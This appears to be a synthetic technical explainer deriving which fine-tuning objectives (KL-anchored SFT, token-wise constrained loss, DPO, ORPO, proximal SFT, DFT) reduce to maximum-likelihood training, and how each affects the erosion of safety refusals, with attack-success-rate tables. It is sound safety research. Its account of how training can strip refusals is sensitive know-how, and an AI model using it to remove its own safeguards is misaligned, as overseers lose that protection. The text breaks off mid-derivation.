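# Which fine-tuning objectives reduce to maximum-likelihood training, and why fine-tuning erodes safety behaviour

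## Background: likelihood training, anchors and safety behaviour

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing language model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, to fit it to a task, a format or a way of answering. The usual method, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), raises the probability that the model assigns to the example answers. Statisticians call this maximum-likelihood training. Researchers have proposed many other fine-tuning objectives, some of which reduce to maximum-likelihood training as one of their parameters approaches a limit.

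Fine-tuning an aligned model, one already trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, also often makes it refuse fewer of those requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, first showed that harmless training data can be enough to reduce refusals. The objective is an obvious possible cause, since it determines which changes in behaviour are penalised during training.

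### Next-token prediction and the SFT loss

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any text so far, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product, which *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) takes as the definition of a language model's distribution over texts. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens,

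$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $y_{<t}$ for the answer's tokens before position $t$. The SFT loss is the negative logarithm of this product, averaged over the example answers:

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Qi and colleagues likewise describe fine-tuning an aligned model as a search for the change in weights that minimizes this sum.

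Suppose a user asks whether two medicines mix, and the example answer has three tokens, "Ask your doctor". The model gives "Ask" a probability of 0.1, then "your" 0.5, then "doctor" 0.8, so the answer has probability 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, 2.30 + 0.69 + 0.22 ≈ 3.22, and most of it comes from the first word. If training raises "Ask" to 0.4 and leaves the other two probabilities unchanged, the answer's probability rises to 0.16 and the loss falls to 1.83. Raising "doctor" to 1 instead would have reduced the loss by only 0.22.

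The direction of a training step follows from the logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, give the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit of token $k$ as $p_k - Q_k$, where $p_k$ is the model's probability for the token and $Q_k$ is the target, which is 1 for the token in the example and 0 for every other token. For the three example tokens the derivatives are −0.9, −0.5 and −0.2, so the step pushes up the logit of "Ask" the most. According to *Learning What to Imitate* (2026), such large updates on improbable tokens can be disruptive. The step also pushes down the logit of every competing token in proportion to that token's probability. If the model gave "I", as in "I can't advise on that", a probability of 0.7, the derivative for "I" is +0.7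 and its logit falls. The formula is the same whether the competing token would have begun a refusal or a pleasantry.

Engineers usually call this the cross-entropy loss. The cross-entropy between a target distribution $Q$ and a model distribution $p$ is $-\sum_k Q_k \log p_k$. When the target puts all its probability on one token, only that token's negative log-probability remains. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of a model's training, uses the same loss on general text. As Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, SFT differs from pretraining in its data and in giving the prompt's tokens zero weight, so that only the answer's tokens contribute to the loss.

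### Where refusals come from

A model that has only been pretrained continues text and does not consistently answer questions or refuse requests. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts a large pretrained model from Meta with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model completes it with George W. Bush, then continues with text about plant breeders' rights and facts about the calendar.

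Lambert describes three kinds of training that developers use afterwards to shape the assistant's behaviour. SFT on example conversations comes first. Preference training then raises the probability of better answers relative to worse ones, either through a separate reward model or directly from pairs of answers, as in direct preference optimization (DPO). Lastly, in reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training raises the probability of those that pass a check, such as whether a mathematical result is correct.

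Models learn refusals in this sequence from examples in the training data. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents the training of an open model family in unusual detail. For the 7-billion-parameter Think model, which reasons at length before answering, about 90,000 of the 2.27 million SFT prompts (4%) come from three safety collections. Safety prompts make up 6% of the 200,000 prompts in the DPO stage, and the list of reinforcement-learning data has no safety category.

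In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested the released model after each stage, along with its Instruct counterpart, which answers without the long reasoning. They used SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, and two automatic judges. A general-purpose Claude model labelled each answer safe or unsafe, and the benchmark's own judge decided whether it fulfilled the request. The figures are the percentages of answers judged unsafe or judged to fulfil the request.

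| Stage | Think, Claude judge | Think, benchmark's judge | Instruct, Claude judge | Instruct, benchmark's judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained base | 39.0 | 55.4 | 39.0 | 55.4 |
| After SFT | 8.9 | 34.9 | 3.0 | 14.2 |
| After DPO | 12.2 | 46.3 | 5.3 | 24.9 |
| After reinforcement learning | 7.6 | 34.6 | 3.9 | 24.1 |

Most of the improvement comes at the SFT stage, which is plain likelihood training on data that include refusals. DPO made both models somewhat worse. At least for the Think model, this may be because the preference pairs set a strong model's answer against a weak model's, and the stronger answer is not necessarily safer. The stages differ in both data and objective, so the table cannot separate their effects.

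Preference training can still improve refusal behaviour. In a case study on Hausa, *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports that adding DPO after SFT cut the refusal rate on harmless prompts to 11%, while the model continued to refuse every harmful prompt.

### Attack success rate

The percentages in the table are closely related to the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully according to a stated judge. Researchers often use ASR to score jailbreaks, which reword a request to get around a model's refusals. In fine-tuning studies, the "attack" is often just the plain request, given to the model before and after training.

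An ASR depends on the set of prompts, the judge and the model's configuration. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two ASRs support a claim about relative safety only when they are valid measurements of comparable quantities. The Instruct model after SFT, for example, had an ASR of 3.0% under one judge and 14.2% under the other. Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning is more reliable when the judge and prompts stay the same, though very small differences still mean little. When Latif and colleagues ran this fine-tuned model twice at the same settings, the ASR under the Claude judge was 3.0% and then 3.9%. Chouldechova and colleagues also note growing doubt about whether refusal is the same as safety. Most fine-tuning studies measure refusal, so their results strictly apply only to refusal.

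### Reference models, anchors and KL divergence

To keep a model from drifting during fine-tuning, a developer can compare it with a frozen copy, usually saved before fine-tuning began. This copy is called the reference model. An anchor is a term in the objective that penalises or limits departure from the reference model.

The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes,

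$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}.$$

It is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are equal and positive otherwise, and it changes when they are swapped. An invented example with two outcomes, refusing and complying, shows the difference.

| Request | Reference refuses | Fine-tuned model refuses | KL(reference ‖ model) | KL(model ‖ reference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful | 99% | 50% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
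| Borderline | 50% | 1% | 1.61 | 0.64 |

On the plainly harmful request, the fine-tuned model complies half the time, whereas the reference almost never did, and KL(model ‖ reference) is the larger divergence. On the borderline request, the fine-tuned model rarely refuses, whereas the reference refused half the time, and KL(reference ‖ model) is larger. If the remaining refusals disappear, KL(reference ‖ model) grows without limit while KL(model ‖ reference) stops at 0.69. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on diffusion models, explains that an outcome the model never produces contributes exactly zero to KL(model ‖ reference).

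A small KL divergence in either order limits how much behaviour can change. By Pinsker's inequality, which *TMPO* also uses, the probability of any outcome can differ between the two distributions by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. If the divergence on a harmful prompt is 0.02, the chance of refusal on that prompt can change by at most ten percentage points.

Fine-tuning objectives use either order of the KL divergence as an anchor. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) adds λ · KL(reference ‖ model) to a reweighted SFT loss, with λ = 0.05 in its experiments. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) writes a general fine-tuning objective as a likelihood term plus β · KL(model ‖ reference). *Olmo 3* drops the KL term from reinforcement learning to allow freer updates, and describes this as common practice.

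Low-rank adapters (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, restrict training in another way. The method freezes each chosen weight matrix and trains only a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 correction has 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. This reduces the computing resources that fine-tuning needs and limits the changes it can make. LoRA is not an anchor, however, because it leaves the loss unchanged and a low-rank correction can still be large.

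Song and colleagues show that, for fixed data, the SFT loss equals the expected KL(data ‖ model) plus a constant. The training answers take the role that the reference model has in an anchor. The loss therefore penalises the model for assigning low probability to answers in the data, and the earlier, aligned model is only the starting point for training.

### Three senses of "reduces to maximum likelihood"

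Claims that some objective "is really just SFT" can mean quite different things, and they differ in what they imply for refusals.

The SFT loss and KL(data ‖ model) differ only by a constant, so their gradients agree at every setting of the weights. This is the strongest form of equivalence. Other objectives reduce to the SFT loss only in a limit. Xie and colleagues describe a family of objectives that train towards a mixed target, with weight γ on the example's token and the remaining 1 − γ spread over alternatives. At γ = 1, the objective is the SFT loss. Swamy and colleagues' objective reduces to its likelihood term when β reaches zero. Where an objective matches SFT in either way, whatever holds for SFT, including safety erosion, also holds for that objective given the same data, starting model and optimiser.

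A weaker claim is that the gradients agree at one point. When SFT has a KL anchor to the starting model, the model and its reference are identical at the first step. It follows from the formulas in *The Gating Mechanism of KV Cache Eviction* (2026) that the gradient of the KL term is zero there, for both forward and reverse KL. Anchored and plain SFT therefore take the same first step and differ afterwards. Forward and reverse KL also agree to leading order near the starting model, so the choice between them matters little until the model has moved some distance.

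Xie and colleagues show that, at any given point in training, any differentiable token-level loss with logit gradient $g$ has the same gradient as a cross-entropy loss with target $Q = p - g$. But this target generally changes as the model changes, and its entries need not lie between 0 and 1. The equivalence therefore describes a single training step and is little help in predicting the outcome of many.

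Two training procedures can share an optimum but reach it by different paths. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a reward model to people's preferences and then trains the language model against it. Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF reaches the same solution as fitting the language model directly to the preferences by maximum likelihood if the reward models and language models can express the same set of functions, both optimisations are exact and there is no reference model. The likelihood in this theorem is that of the preference judgements, not the SFT loss on example answers. Swamy and colleagues also started from the observation that the two methods perform differently in practice, with RLHF usually ahead. A shared optimum is weak evidence that two procedures affect refusals in the same way, because real fine-tuning often stops after a few passes over the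 data, and a large network can fit the same examples with many different settings of its weights.

An objective that is maximum-likelihood training, or nearly so, may contain nothing that protects refusals. Suppose a dataset contains only cookery questions, and two models give its recipes exactly the same probabilities. Their SFT losses are identical, even if one model refuses every request for help with a weapon and the other refuses none. An anchor can distinguish the models only if it has some weight and training evaluates it on text where they differ, which a cookery dataset may never supply.

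## Derivations: objectives that compare the model with a reference

Most objectives of this kind involve only three next-token distributions. At a given point in an answer, let $d_k$ be the share of training examples that continue with token $k$, $r_k$ the reference model's probability for that token, and $p_k$ the probability from the model being trained. The same prompt and partial answer seldom occur twice in fine-tuning data, so $d$ usually puts all its weight on one token.

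In the earlier example about two medicines, the model before fine-tuning gave a probability of 0.1 to "Ask", the first word of the training answer, and 0.7 to "I", the start of a refusal. That model is the reference here.

### A penalty on KL(reference ‖ model)

The simplest anchored objective adds λ · KL(reference ‖ model) to the SFT loss. At one position it is

$$-\sum_k d_k \log p_k + \lambda \sum_k r_k \log \frac{r_k}{p_k}.$$

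The terms in $r_k \log r_k$ do not depend on the model and drop out as a constant. What remains is

$$-\sum_k (d_k + \lambda r_k)\log p_k = -(1+\lambda)\sum_k Q_k \log p_k, \qquad Q_k = \frac{d_k + \lambda r_k}{1+\lambda}.$$

The entries of $Q$ add to 1, so this is an ordinary cross-entropy with $Q$ as its target, multiplied by 1 + λ. A cross-entropy is a KL divergence from its target plus a constant, as Lambert shows for the SFT loss, so the optimum is the mixture $Q$.

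For "Ask", the data value is 1 and the reference value is 0.1. The optimum is 1.1/2 = 0.55 at λ = 1 and 1.01/1.1 ≈ 0.918 at λ = 0.1. For "I", the optimum is 0.35 at λ = 1 and 0.064 at λ = 0.1. Every token except the example's keeps a fraction λ/(1 + λ) of its reference probability, so the relative odds among those tokens don't change. These values assume the model can fit each position separately. In practice, all positions share the same weights, so training reaches a compromise between them.

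As λ approaches zero, the loss, gradient and optimum all converge to those of SFT. As λ grows without limit, the optimum approaches the reference model. For values in between, the objective is still maximum-likelihood training, but on different data. Replacing a fraction λ/(1 + λ) of the target tokens with tokens sampled from the reference model at the same positions would give the same expected loss, up to scale. At λ = 0.1, that is one target in eleven.

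Speech researchers knew this result well before language models. In *KL-Divergence Regularized Deep Neural Network Adaptation For Improved Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2013) adapted recognisers to small datasets and showed that the penalty amounts to changing the target distribution. *Speaker Adaptation for Attention-Based End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2019) gives the new target as a linear interpolation between the correct label and the unadapted model's output. *DNN adaptation by automatic quality estimation of ASR hypotheses* (2017) adds that the original network could have been trained with a criterion other than cross-entropy. Likewise, the reference model can be a language model aligned through preference training or reinforcement learning, because the derivation uses only its output probabilities.

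*SoFT* (2026) starts from the target instead of the penalty. It sets a floor τ for the example token's probability. If the base model already gives the token more than τ, the target is the base model's distribution. Otherwise the target is

$$Q = a\,d + (1-a)\,r, \qquad a = \frac{\tau - r_y}{1 - r_y},$$

where $r_y$ is the base model's probability for the example token. With $r_y$ = 0.1 and τ = 0.6, $a$ is 0.556 and the target for "Ask" is exactly 0.6. The KL penalty above has the same optimum at λ = 0.8. A single λ treats all tokens alike, whereas the floor produces a different λ at each token and leaves alone those that the base model already predicts well. As τ approaches 1, the target becomes the data and the loss becomes the SFT loss.

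### The same penalty in the reverse order

Swamy and colleagues evaluate their KL(model ‖ reference) penalty on answers sampled from the model. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compare six objectives in *Objective Matters* and use the same order of arguments in their KL penalty. Their printed formula subtracts the penalty from the loss, which would reward departure from the reference, but they describe it as a constraint, which shows that they mean to add it.

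The optimum is no longer a simple mixture. Let $z$ be the model's probability for "Ask" and $r$ the reference's. The divergence splits into a part for the choice between "Ask" and everything else, and a part for how the model divides the rest. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this split for correct and incorrect answers. For any fixed $z$, the penalty is smallest when the other tokens keep their reference proportions, which leaves only $z$ to choose. The quantity to minimise is

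$$-\log z + \lambda\left[z\log\frac{z}{r} + (1-z)\log\frac{1-z}{1-r}\right],$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$z\left[\log\frac{z}{1-z} - \log\frac{r}{1-r}\right] = \frac{1}{\lambda}.$$

The solutions for $r$ = 0.1 differ sharply from the mixture at small λ. The table shows the total probability that each optimum leaves for tokens other than "Ask". Before training, those tokens had a total probability of 90%.

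| λ | KL(reference ‖ model) | KL(model ‖ reference) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 8.2% | 0.04% |
| 0.05 | 4.3% | 0.000002% |

The remainder shrinks roughly in proportion to λ with KL(reference ‖ model) and roughly as $9e^{-1/\lambda}$ with KL(model ‖ reference). Both objectives reduce to SFT in loss, gradient and optimum as λ approaches zero, but the one with KL(model ‖ reference) does so much faster. At λ = 0.1, its optimum is already almost indistinguishable from that of SFT. Two studies that both report "a KL penalty of 0.1" may therefore have anchored the model to the reference with very different strength, unless training stopped while the model was still close to the reference, where the two divergences are nearly equal.

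The gradients explain the difference. For KL(reference ‖ model), the derivative with respect to the logit of token $k$ is $p_k - r_k$. For KL(model ‖ reference), *LEAF-OPD* (2026) derives

$$p_k\left[\log\frac{p_k}{r_k} - \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,r)\right].$$

The factor $p_k$ shrinks the gradient almost to zero for a token that the model has almost stopped producing. Suppose training has pushed "I" down to 0.001 and "Ask" up to 0.998, with 0.001 left for all other tokens. The upward pull on the logit of "I" is then 0.699λ with KL(reference ‖ model) and about 0.009λ with KL(model ‖ reference), which is about eighty times weaker. An anchor on KL(model ‖ reference) can therefore slow the loss of a refusal opening, but it does little to restore one that training has already removed.

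### The token-wise constrained loss

An objective can also use the reference to decide how strongly to train on each token. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that alignment had changed their models' output mainly in its first few tokens, and designed a loss to limit changes there. With $p$ and $r$ now standing for the two models' probabilities of the example token, the loss at one position is

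$$-\frac{2}{\beta}\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{p}{r}\right), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

Write Δ = log(r/p), which is negative once the token has become more probable than it was under the reference. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(u)$ is $-\sigma(-u)$, and the chain rule brings out a factor β that cancels the one in the denominator. The gradient is therefore

$$-\,2\sigma(\beta\Delta)\,\nabla\log p,$$

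which is the SFT gradient multiplied by a token weight

$$w = 2\sigma(\beta\Delta) = \frac{2}{1+(p/r)^{\beta}}.$$

Suppose a token's probability rises from 0.02 to 0.2, so that p/r is 10. At β = 0.1 the weight is 2/(1 + 1.259) ≈ 0.885, and training continues almost as in SFT. At β = 2 it is 2/(1 + 100) ≈ 0.02, and training on that token nearly stops. If a token becomes less probable than under the reference, its weight rises above 1, up to a limit of 2.

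The weight falls to one half when p/r reaches $3^{1/\beta}$, which is 1.7 at β = 2, 9 at β = 0.5 and about 59,000 at β = 0.1. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 from the sixth onward. The later tokens are therefore almost unconstrained. A token whose probability starts at 0.02 can grow at most fiftyfold, so at β = 0.1 its weight never drops below 0.8.

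As β approaches zero, $w$ approaches 1 for any fixed pair of probabilities, so the gradient becomes the SFT gradient. But the loss diverges, because it contains the constant (2/β) log 2. Qi and colleagues subtract that constant and another that depends only on the reference, and show that the remainder differs from the cross-entropy by at most βΔ²/2 per token.

As β goes to infinity, the loss approaches 2 max(Δ, 0). The weight is then 2 for a token that has fallen below its reference probability and 0 for one that has risen above it. The paper proves that if every token in the vocabulary occurs in the data after every context, this limiting loss is zero only when the model matches the aligned model. Fine-tuning data rarely meet this condition. With one continuation per context, the limiting loss is zero for any model that gives the example token at least its reference probability, no matter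 how the model distributes the remaining probability.

At any finite β, the loss still falls whenever the example token becomes more probable. If the data contains only one continuation per context, the loss is lowest when that continuation has probability 1, as in SFT. The KL penalties keep the optimum from matching the data exactly, whereas this loss only slows the model's progress towards that match. Its protection therefore depends on training ending before the probabilities of the down-weighted tokens have changed much.

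It also offers no protection at the first step. Training starts from the aligned model, so p = r, Δ = 0 and $w$ = 1 for any β. The factor 2/β makes this initial weight exactly 1. Since a large first step could do damage before the weights take effect, Qi and colleagues raise the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmful examples produced an ASR of 29.1% without this warm-up and 4.6% with it.

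### Preference losses and DFT with an anchor

Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) does not use a frozen reference model. It compares a preferred answer $y^+$ with a rejected answer $y^-$ under the model in training. In the form that Vennemeyer and colleagues give, the loss is

$$-\log p(y^+) - \lambda\log\sigma\big(\log p(y^+) - \log p(y^-)\big).$$

At λ = 0, this is the SFT loss on the preferred answers, so ORPO has the same gradient as SFT. Hong and colleagues, who introduced ORPO in 2024, compare odds rather than probabilities, but this does not change the limit. When λ is above zero, the gradient raises the probability of the preferred answer somewhat more strongly than SFT does, and lowers the probability of the rejected answer. Vennemeyer and colleagues include unsafe responses among the rejected answers, so the extra term also trains the model on safety data that SFT does not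 use.

DPO has no such limit. Its loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta M)$, where

$$M = \log\frac{p(y^+)}{r(y^+)} - \log\frac{p(y^-)}{r(y^-)}.$$

For small β the loss is approximately log 2 − βM/2. The reference probabilities are constants, so the gradient, after division by β/2, approaches

$$-\nabla\log p(y^+) + \nabla\log p(y^-).$$

This is a contrast of two likelihoods with equal weight on each, so the loss can fall while the preferred answer becomes less probable. If both answers start with probability 0.04, and training reduces the preferred one to 0.02 and the rejected one to 0.002, the contrast improves by log 10 ≈ 2.3. Under likelihood training on the preferred answer, the same change would raise the loss by 0.69, because that answer's probability has halved.

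The rejected answer prevents the DPO loss from reducing to SFT. Without it, the loss becomes $-\log\sigma(\beta\log(p(y^+)/r(y^+)))$, which is the constrained loss of the previous subsection applied to a whole answer, except that the factor 2/β is missing. Multiplied by that factor, it reduces to SFT as β approaches zero.

The reweighted loss inside anchored supervised fine-tuning (ASFT) is that of dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), which multiplies each token's SFT gradient by the model's current probability of that token. Letting the anchor's weight λ go to zero therefore leaves DFT, not SFT. The anchor also works differently here than when it is attached to SFT. With $p_y$ for the current probability of the example token, the derivative with respect to the logit of token $k$ is

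$$p_y\,(p_k - d_k) + \lambda\,(p_k - r_k).$$

The anchor's weight relative to the example depends on the size of λ relative to $p_y$. At λ = 0.05, the value in the ASFT experiments, the anchor has half the weight of the example when $p_y$ is 0.1, and five times its weight when $p_y$ is 0.01. The updates for "Ask" stop where the derivative is zero. At λ = 0.05 this is at 0.955, almost the same as the 0.957 for anchored SFT, which uses the same penalty. At λ = 1 the stopping points are much further apart, at 0.316 for ASFT and 0.55 for anchored SFT.

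Objectives with similar endpoints can still produce different models. Zhu, Su and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 10,000 medical questions and measured average accuracy on three medical tests. It was 31.4% before training, 31.0% after SFT with a KL term and 42.0% after ASFT. If the two runs used the same λ, the gap probably comes from the path taken during training, since DFT makes its largest updates on different tokens than SFT does. The paper's reference is typically the pretrained model. Keeping an aligned model's refusals during fine-tuning would require using the aligned model as the reference, because a pretrained reference pulls training towards a model that refuses much less.

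### Proximal SFT and the probability ratio

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, borrow a device from reinforcement learning that limits how far one round of updates can move a model. Let R be the example token's current probability divided by its probability under an older copy of the model. Proximal SFT maximises

$$\min\big(R,\ \mathrm{clip}(R,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\big),$$

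where "clip" cuts R off at the two stated bounds. The gradient of R is $R\,\nabla\log p$, so a token's weight is R until it exceeds 1 + ε, and zero after that. The lower bound never takes effect, because the minimum selects R whenever R is below it.

Removing the clip leaves $R\,\nabla\log p$, which is the SFT gradient multiplied by the probability ratio, so it does not restore SFT. For the token that rises from 0.02 to 0.2, the weight without a clip is 10, compared with 0.02 under the constrained loss at β = 2. Tokens that have already improved get still larger updates. This fits the large, unstable gradients and strongly fluctuating results that Zhu, Xie and colleagues observed without the clip.

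Refreshing the older copy before every step restores SFT. R is then always 1 when the program computes the gradient, so the clip never takes effect and each step is an SFT step for any positive ε. If the copy stays in place for several steps, only the first matches SFT.

If the copy never changes and there is no clip, even the optimum can differ from SFT's. Suppose the data contain two equally common answers to the same question, whose first words have reference probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3. SFT converges to a probability of 0.5 for each word. Maximising the average ratio puts all the probability on the word with the lower reference probability, because each unit of probability there adds three times as much to the objective. With a single answer per context, both objectives reach their optimum when that answer has a probability of 1.

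With clipping and a reference copy that is never refreshed, a token's probability can rise by little more than a factor of 1 + ε. At ε = 0.28, the setting in the main experiments, a token that starts at probability 0.02 stops receiving updates once it passes 0.0256. If the copy is refreshed periodically, raising the probability from 0.02 to 0.2 takes about ten refresh intervals, provided no single step overshoots the bound by much.

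The experiments follow this pattern. Zhu, Xie and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on mathematical reasoning and tested it on problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and on IFEval, which measures how well a model follows explicit instructions.

| Training | AIME 2024 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3% | 73.9% |
| Proximal SFT, copy never refreshed | 13.0% | 76.5% |
| Proximal SFT, refreshed every 16 steps | 21.6% | 69.3% |
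| Proximal SFT, refreshed every 8 steps | 19.4% | 73.0% |
| Proximal SFT, refreshed every 4 steps | 22.5% | 72.1% |
| SFT | 22.1% | 54.4% |
| SFT, lower learning rate | 21.3% | 68.9% |

A reference copy that is never refreshed keeps the model close to its starting point, while refreshing the copy often lets the model learn about as much mathematics as it does with SFT. The model follows instructions much better with the clip than with SFT, but cutting the SFT learning rate to a quarter closes most of that gap, so the clip may help here largely by keeping updates small.

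Importance-weighted SFT (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) also weights the log-likelihood by a ratio to a reference. Zhu, Xie and colleagues ran it with the ratio clipped to between 0.2 and 1.8. If the weight is held constant in the gradient computation, a token whose ratio reaches the upper bound continues to train at weight 1.8, whereas Proximal SFT would stop training on it. Setting both bounds to 1 gives SFT.

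### Moving anchors

A refreshed copy is already a kind of moving reference. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control*, build a whole method, Anchored Learning, on one. They first run ordinary SFT and save the result. They then return to the starting model and train it in rounds. At the start of round $t$, they mix the current model $p^{(t)}$ with the saved SFT model $s$ to form a target,

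$$Q^{(t)} = (1-\alpha)\,p^{(t)} + \alpha\,s,$$

and train the model towards that target by minimising KL(target ‖ model). They then form a new target from the updated model.

If each round fits its target exactly, the next model is the target, and subtracting $s$ from both sides gives

$$p^{(t+1)} - s = (1-\alpha)\big(p^{(t)} - s\big), \qquad p^{(t)} - s = (1-\alpha)^t\big(p^{(0)} - s\big).$$

The gap to the SFT solution shrinks by the same factor every round, and Wang and colleagues prove that KL(model ‖ SFT model) falls at least as fast. Suppose the SFT model gives "Ask" a probability of 0.98 and α = 0.5. The model's probability then rises from 0.1 to 0.54, 0.76, 0.87, 0.925 and 0.953. After the default five rounds, 1/32 of the gap remains, and more rounds would shrink it toward zero.

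The pull of a frozen anchor, λ(p − r), grows as the model moves away from the reference, and it balances the pull of the data at a point short of the SFT solution. The target in Anchored Learning contains the current model, so it never draws the model back to where training began. This moving anchor changes the path of training but not its endpoint, although stopping early can still leave the model short of that endpoint, as it can in SFT.

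At the start of a round, the logit gradient is $p - Q = \alpha(p - s)$. If the target were refreshed at every step, Anchored Learning would be plain training towards the SFT model with the learning rate multiplied by α. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale gradients by their recent size, would cancel most of that factor. Anchored Learning instead makes several passes over the data in each round, so it is not quite the same as using a smaller learning rate.

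In one of the paper's comparisons, the training path made a measurable difference to the model's other abilities, even though performance on the task was almost equal. On synthetic mathematics problems, Anchored Learning brought a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to 93.6% accuracy, and SFT at a tenth of the usual learning rate brought it to 93.0%. On general tests, the model scored 57.1% before training, 53.3% after Anchored Learning and 49.6% after the slower SFT.

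The convergence result assumes exact fitting and a mixture of probabilities. By default the method mixes logits instead, which gives a normalised geometric average of the two models. The conclusion still holds under exact fitting, because the difference in log-odds between any two tokens shrinks by the factor 1 − α each round. Wang and colleagues prove their results only for inputs in the training data, so the theorem does not cover how the model answers other requests.

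*Learning What to Imitate* uses a target that mixes the current student's distribution with that of a stronger teacher model. At each token, it sets the teacher's share α from the student's entropy, a measure of how spread out the student's predictions are, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the target is the student itself, so the gradient vanishes, and at α = 1 the student trains on the teacher's full distribution. If the example token replaced the teacher's distribution, the gradient would be α(p − d), which is SFT with token weight α.

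The strength of this gate depends on the chosen function. At a scaled entropy of 0.1, the square gives the teacher a share of 0.01, while the fourth root gives it 0.56. The paper uses the square when the student trains on its own samples, and the fourth root when the mixture generates a fixed set of training answers in advance. Training on those fixed answers is plain SFT, because the mixing happens only while they are being generated.

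### Changes to the input

Two of the methods in the comparison by Vennemeyer and colleagues leave the SFT loss unchanged. Conditional fine-tuning puts a control marker $c$, such as a label for safe answers, in front of the prompt and minimises

$$-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid c, x, y_{<t}).$$

Inoculation prompting rewrites some training prompts to explicitly ask for an undesirable behaviour, such as using a logical fallacy, and then trains on the answers as usual. This is meant to teach the model to associate the behaviour with the instruction and not display it when the instruction is absent.

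Both are maximum-likelihood training on altered inputs, so no parameter needs to approach a limit. The gradient at each token is still $p_k - d_k$, computed after a different prompt. If either method preserves refusals better than plain SFT, the altered inputs are the cause, since the objective is the same. The result also depends on the prompt at test time. Vennemeyer and colleagues include the control marker when they use the conditionally trained model, so its score measures behaviour with the marker present.

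### Limits of the reference-based objectives

The last column assumes that training starts from the reference model, where there is one.

| Objective | Reference | Limit | Result | Sense of reduction to SFT | First step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT + λ · KL(reference ‖ model) | Frozen | λ → 0 | SFT | Loss, gradient and optimum | Same as SFT |
| SFT + λ · KL(model ‖ reference) | Frozen | λ → 0 | SFT | Loss, gradient and optimum | Same as SFT |
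| SoFT | Frozen | Floor τ → 1 | SFT | Loss, gradient and optimum | SFT gradient times $a$ |
| Token-wise constrained loss | Frozen | β → 0 | SFT | Loss up to a constant, and gradient; same optimum at any finite β with one continuation per context | Same as SFT |
| ORPO | None | λ → 0 | SFT on preferred answers | Loss and gradient | SFT plus a contrast |
| DPO | Frozen | β → 0, rescaled | Contrast of two likelihoods | None | Contrast |
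| ASFT | Frozen | λ → 0 | DFT | None | Same as DFT |
| Proximal SFT, copy refreshed every step | Moving | None needed | SFT | Gradient at every step | Same as SFT |
| Proximal SFT, permanent copy | Frozen | ε → ∞ | SFT gradient times probability ratio | First step; same optimum with one continuation per context | Same as SFT |
| Importance-weighted SFT | Frozen | Both bounds → 1 | SFT | Gradient | Same as SFT |
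| Anchored Learning | Moving | Rounds → ∞, exact fitting | SFT solution | Optimum on the training data | α times the gradient towards the SFT model, when mixing probabilities |
| Conditional fine-tuning, inoculation prompting | None | None needed | SFT on altered inputs | Same loss | Same as SFT on those inputs |

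## Derivations: objectives that reweight tokens or use rewards

Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), which weights each token by its current probability, needs no reference model and has no parameter of its own to take to a limit. But it belongs to a family of losses that does have one. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, write the loss at one token as

$$f_\alpha(p) = \frac{1-p^{\alpha}}{\alpha},$$

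where $p$ is the model's probability of the example token.

### From SFT to DFT by one exponent

When α is small, $p^\alpha = e^{\alpha \log p} \approx 1 + \alpha \log p$, so the loss approaches $-\log p$, the SFT loss. The derivative of $f_\alpha$ with respect to $p$ is $-p^{\alpha-1}$, and $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, which gives

$$\nabla f_\alpha = -p^{\alpha}\,\nabla\log p.$$

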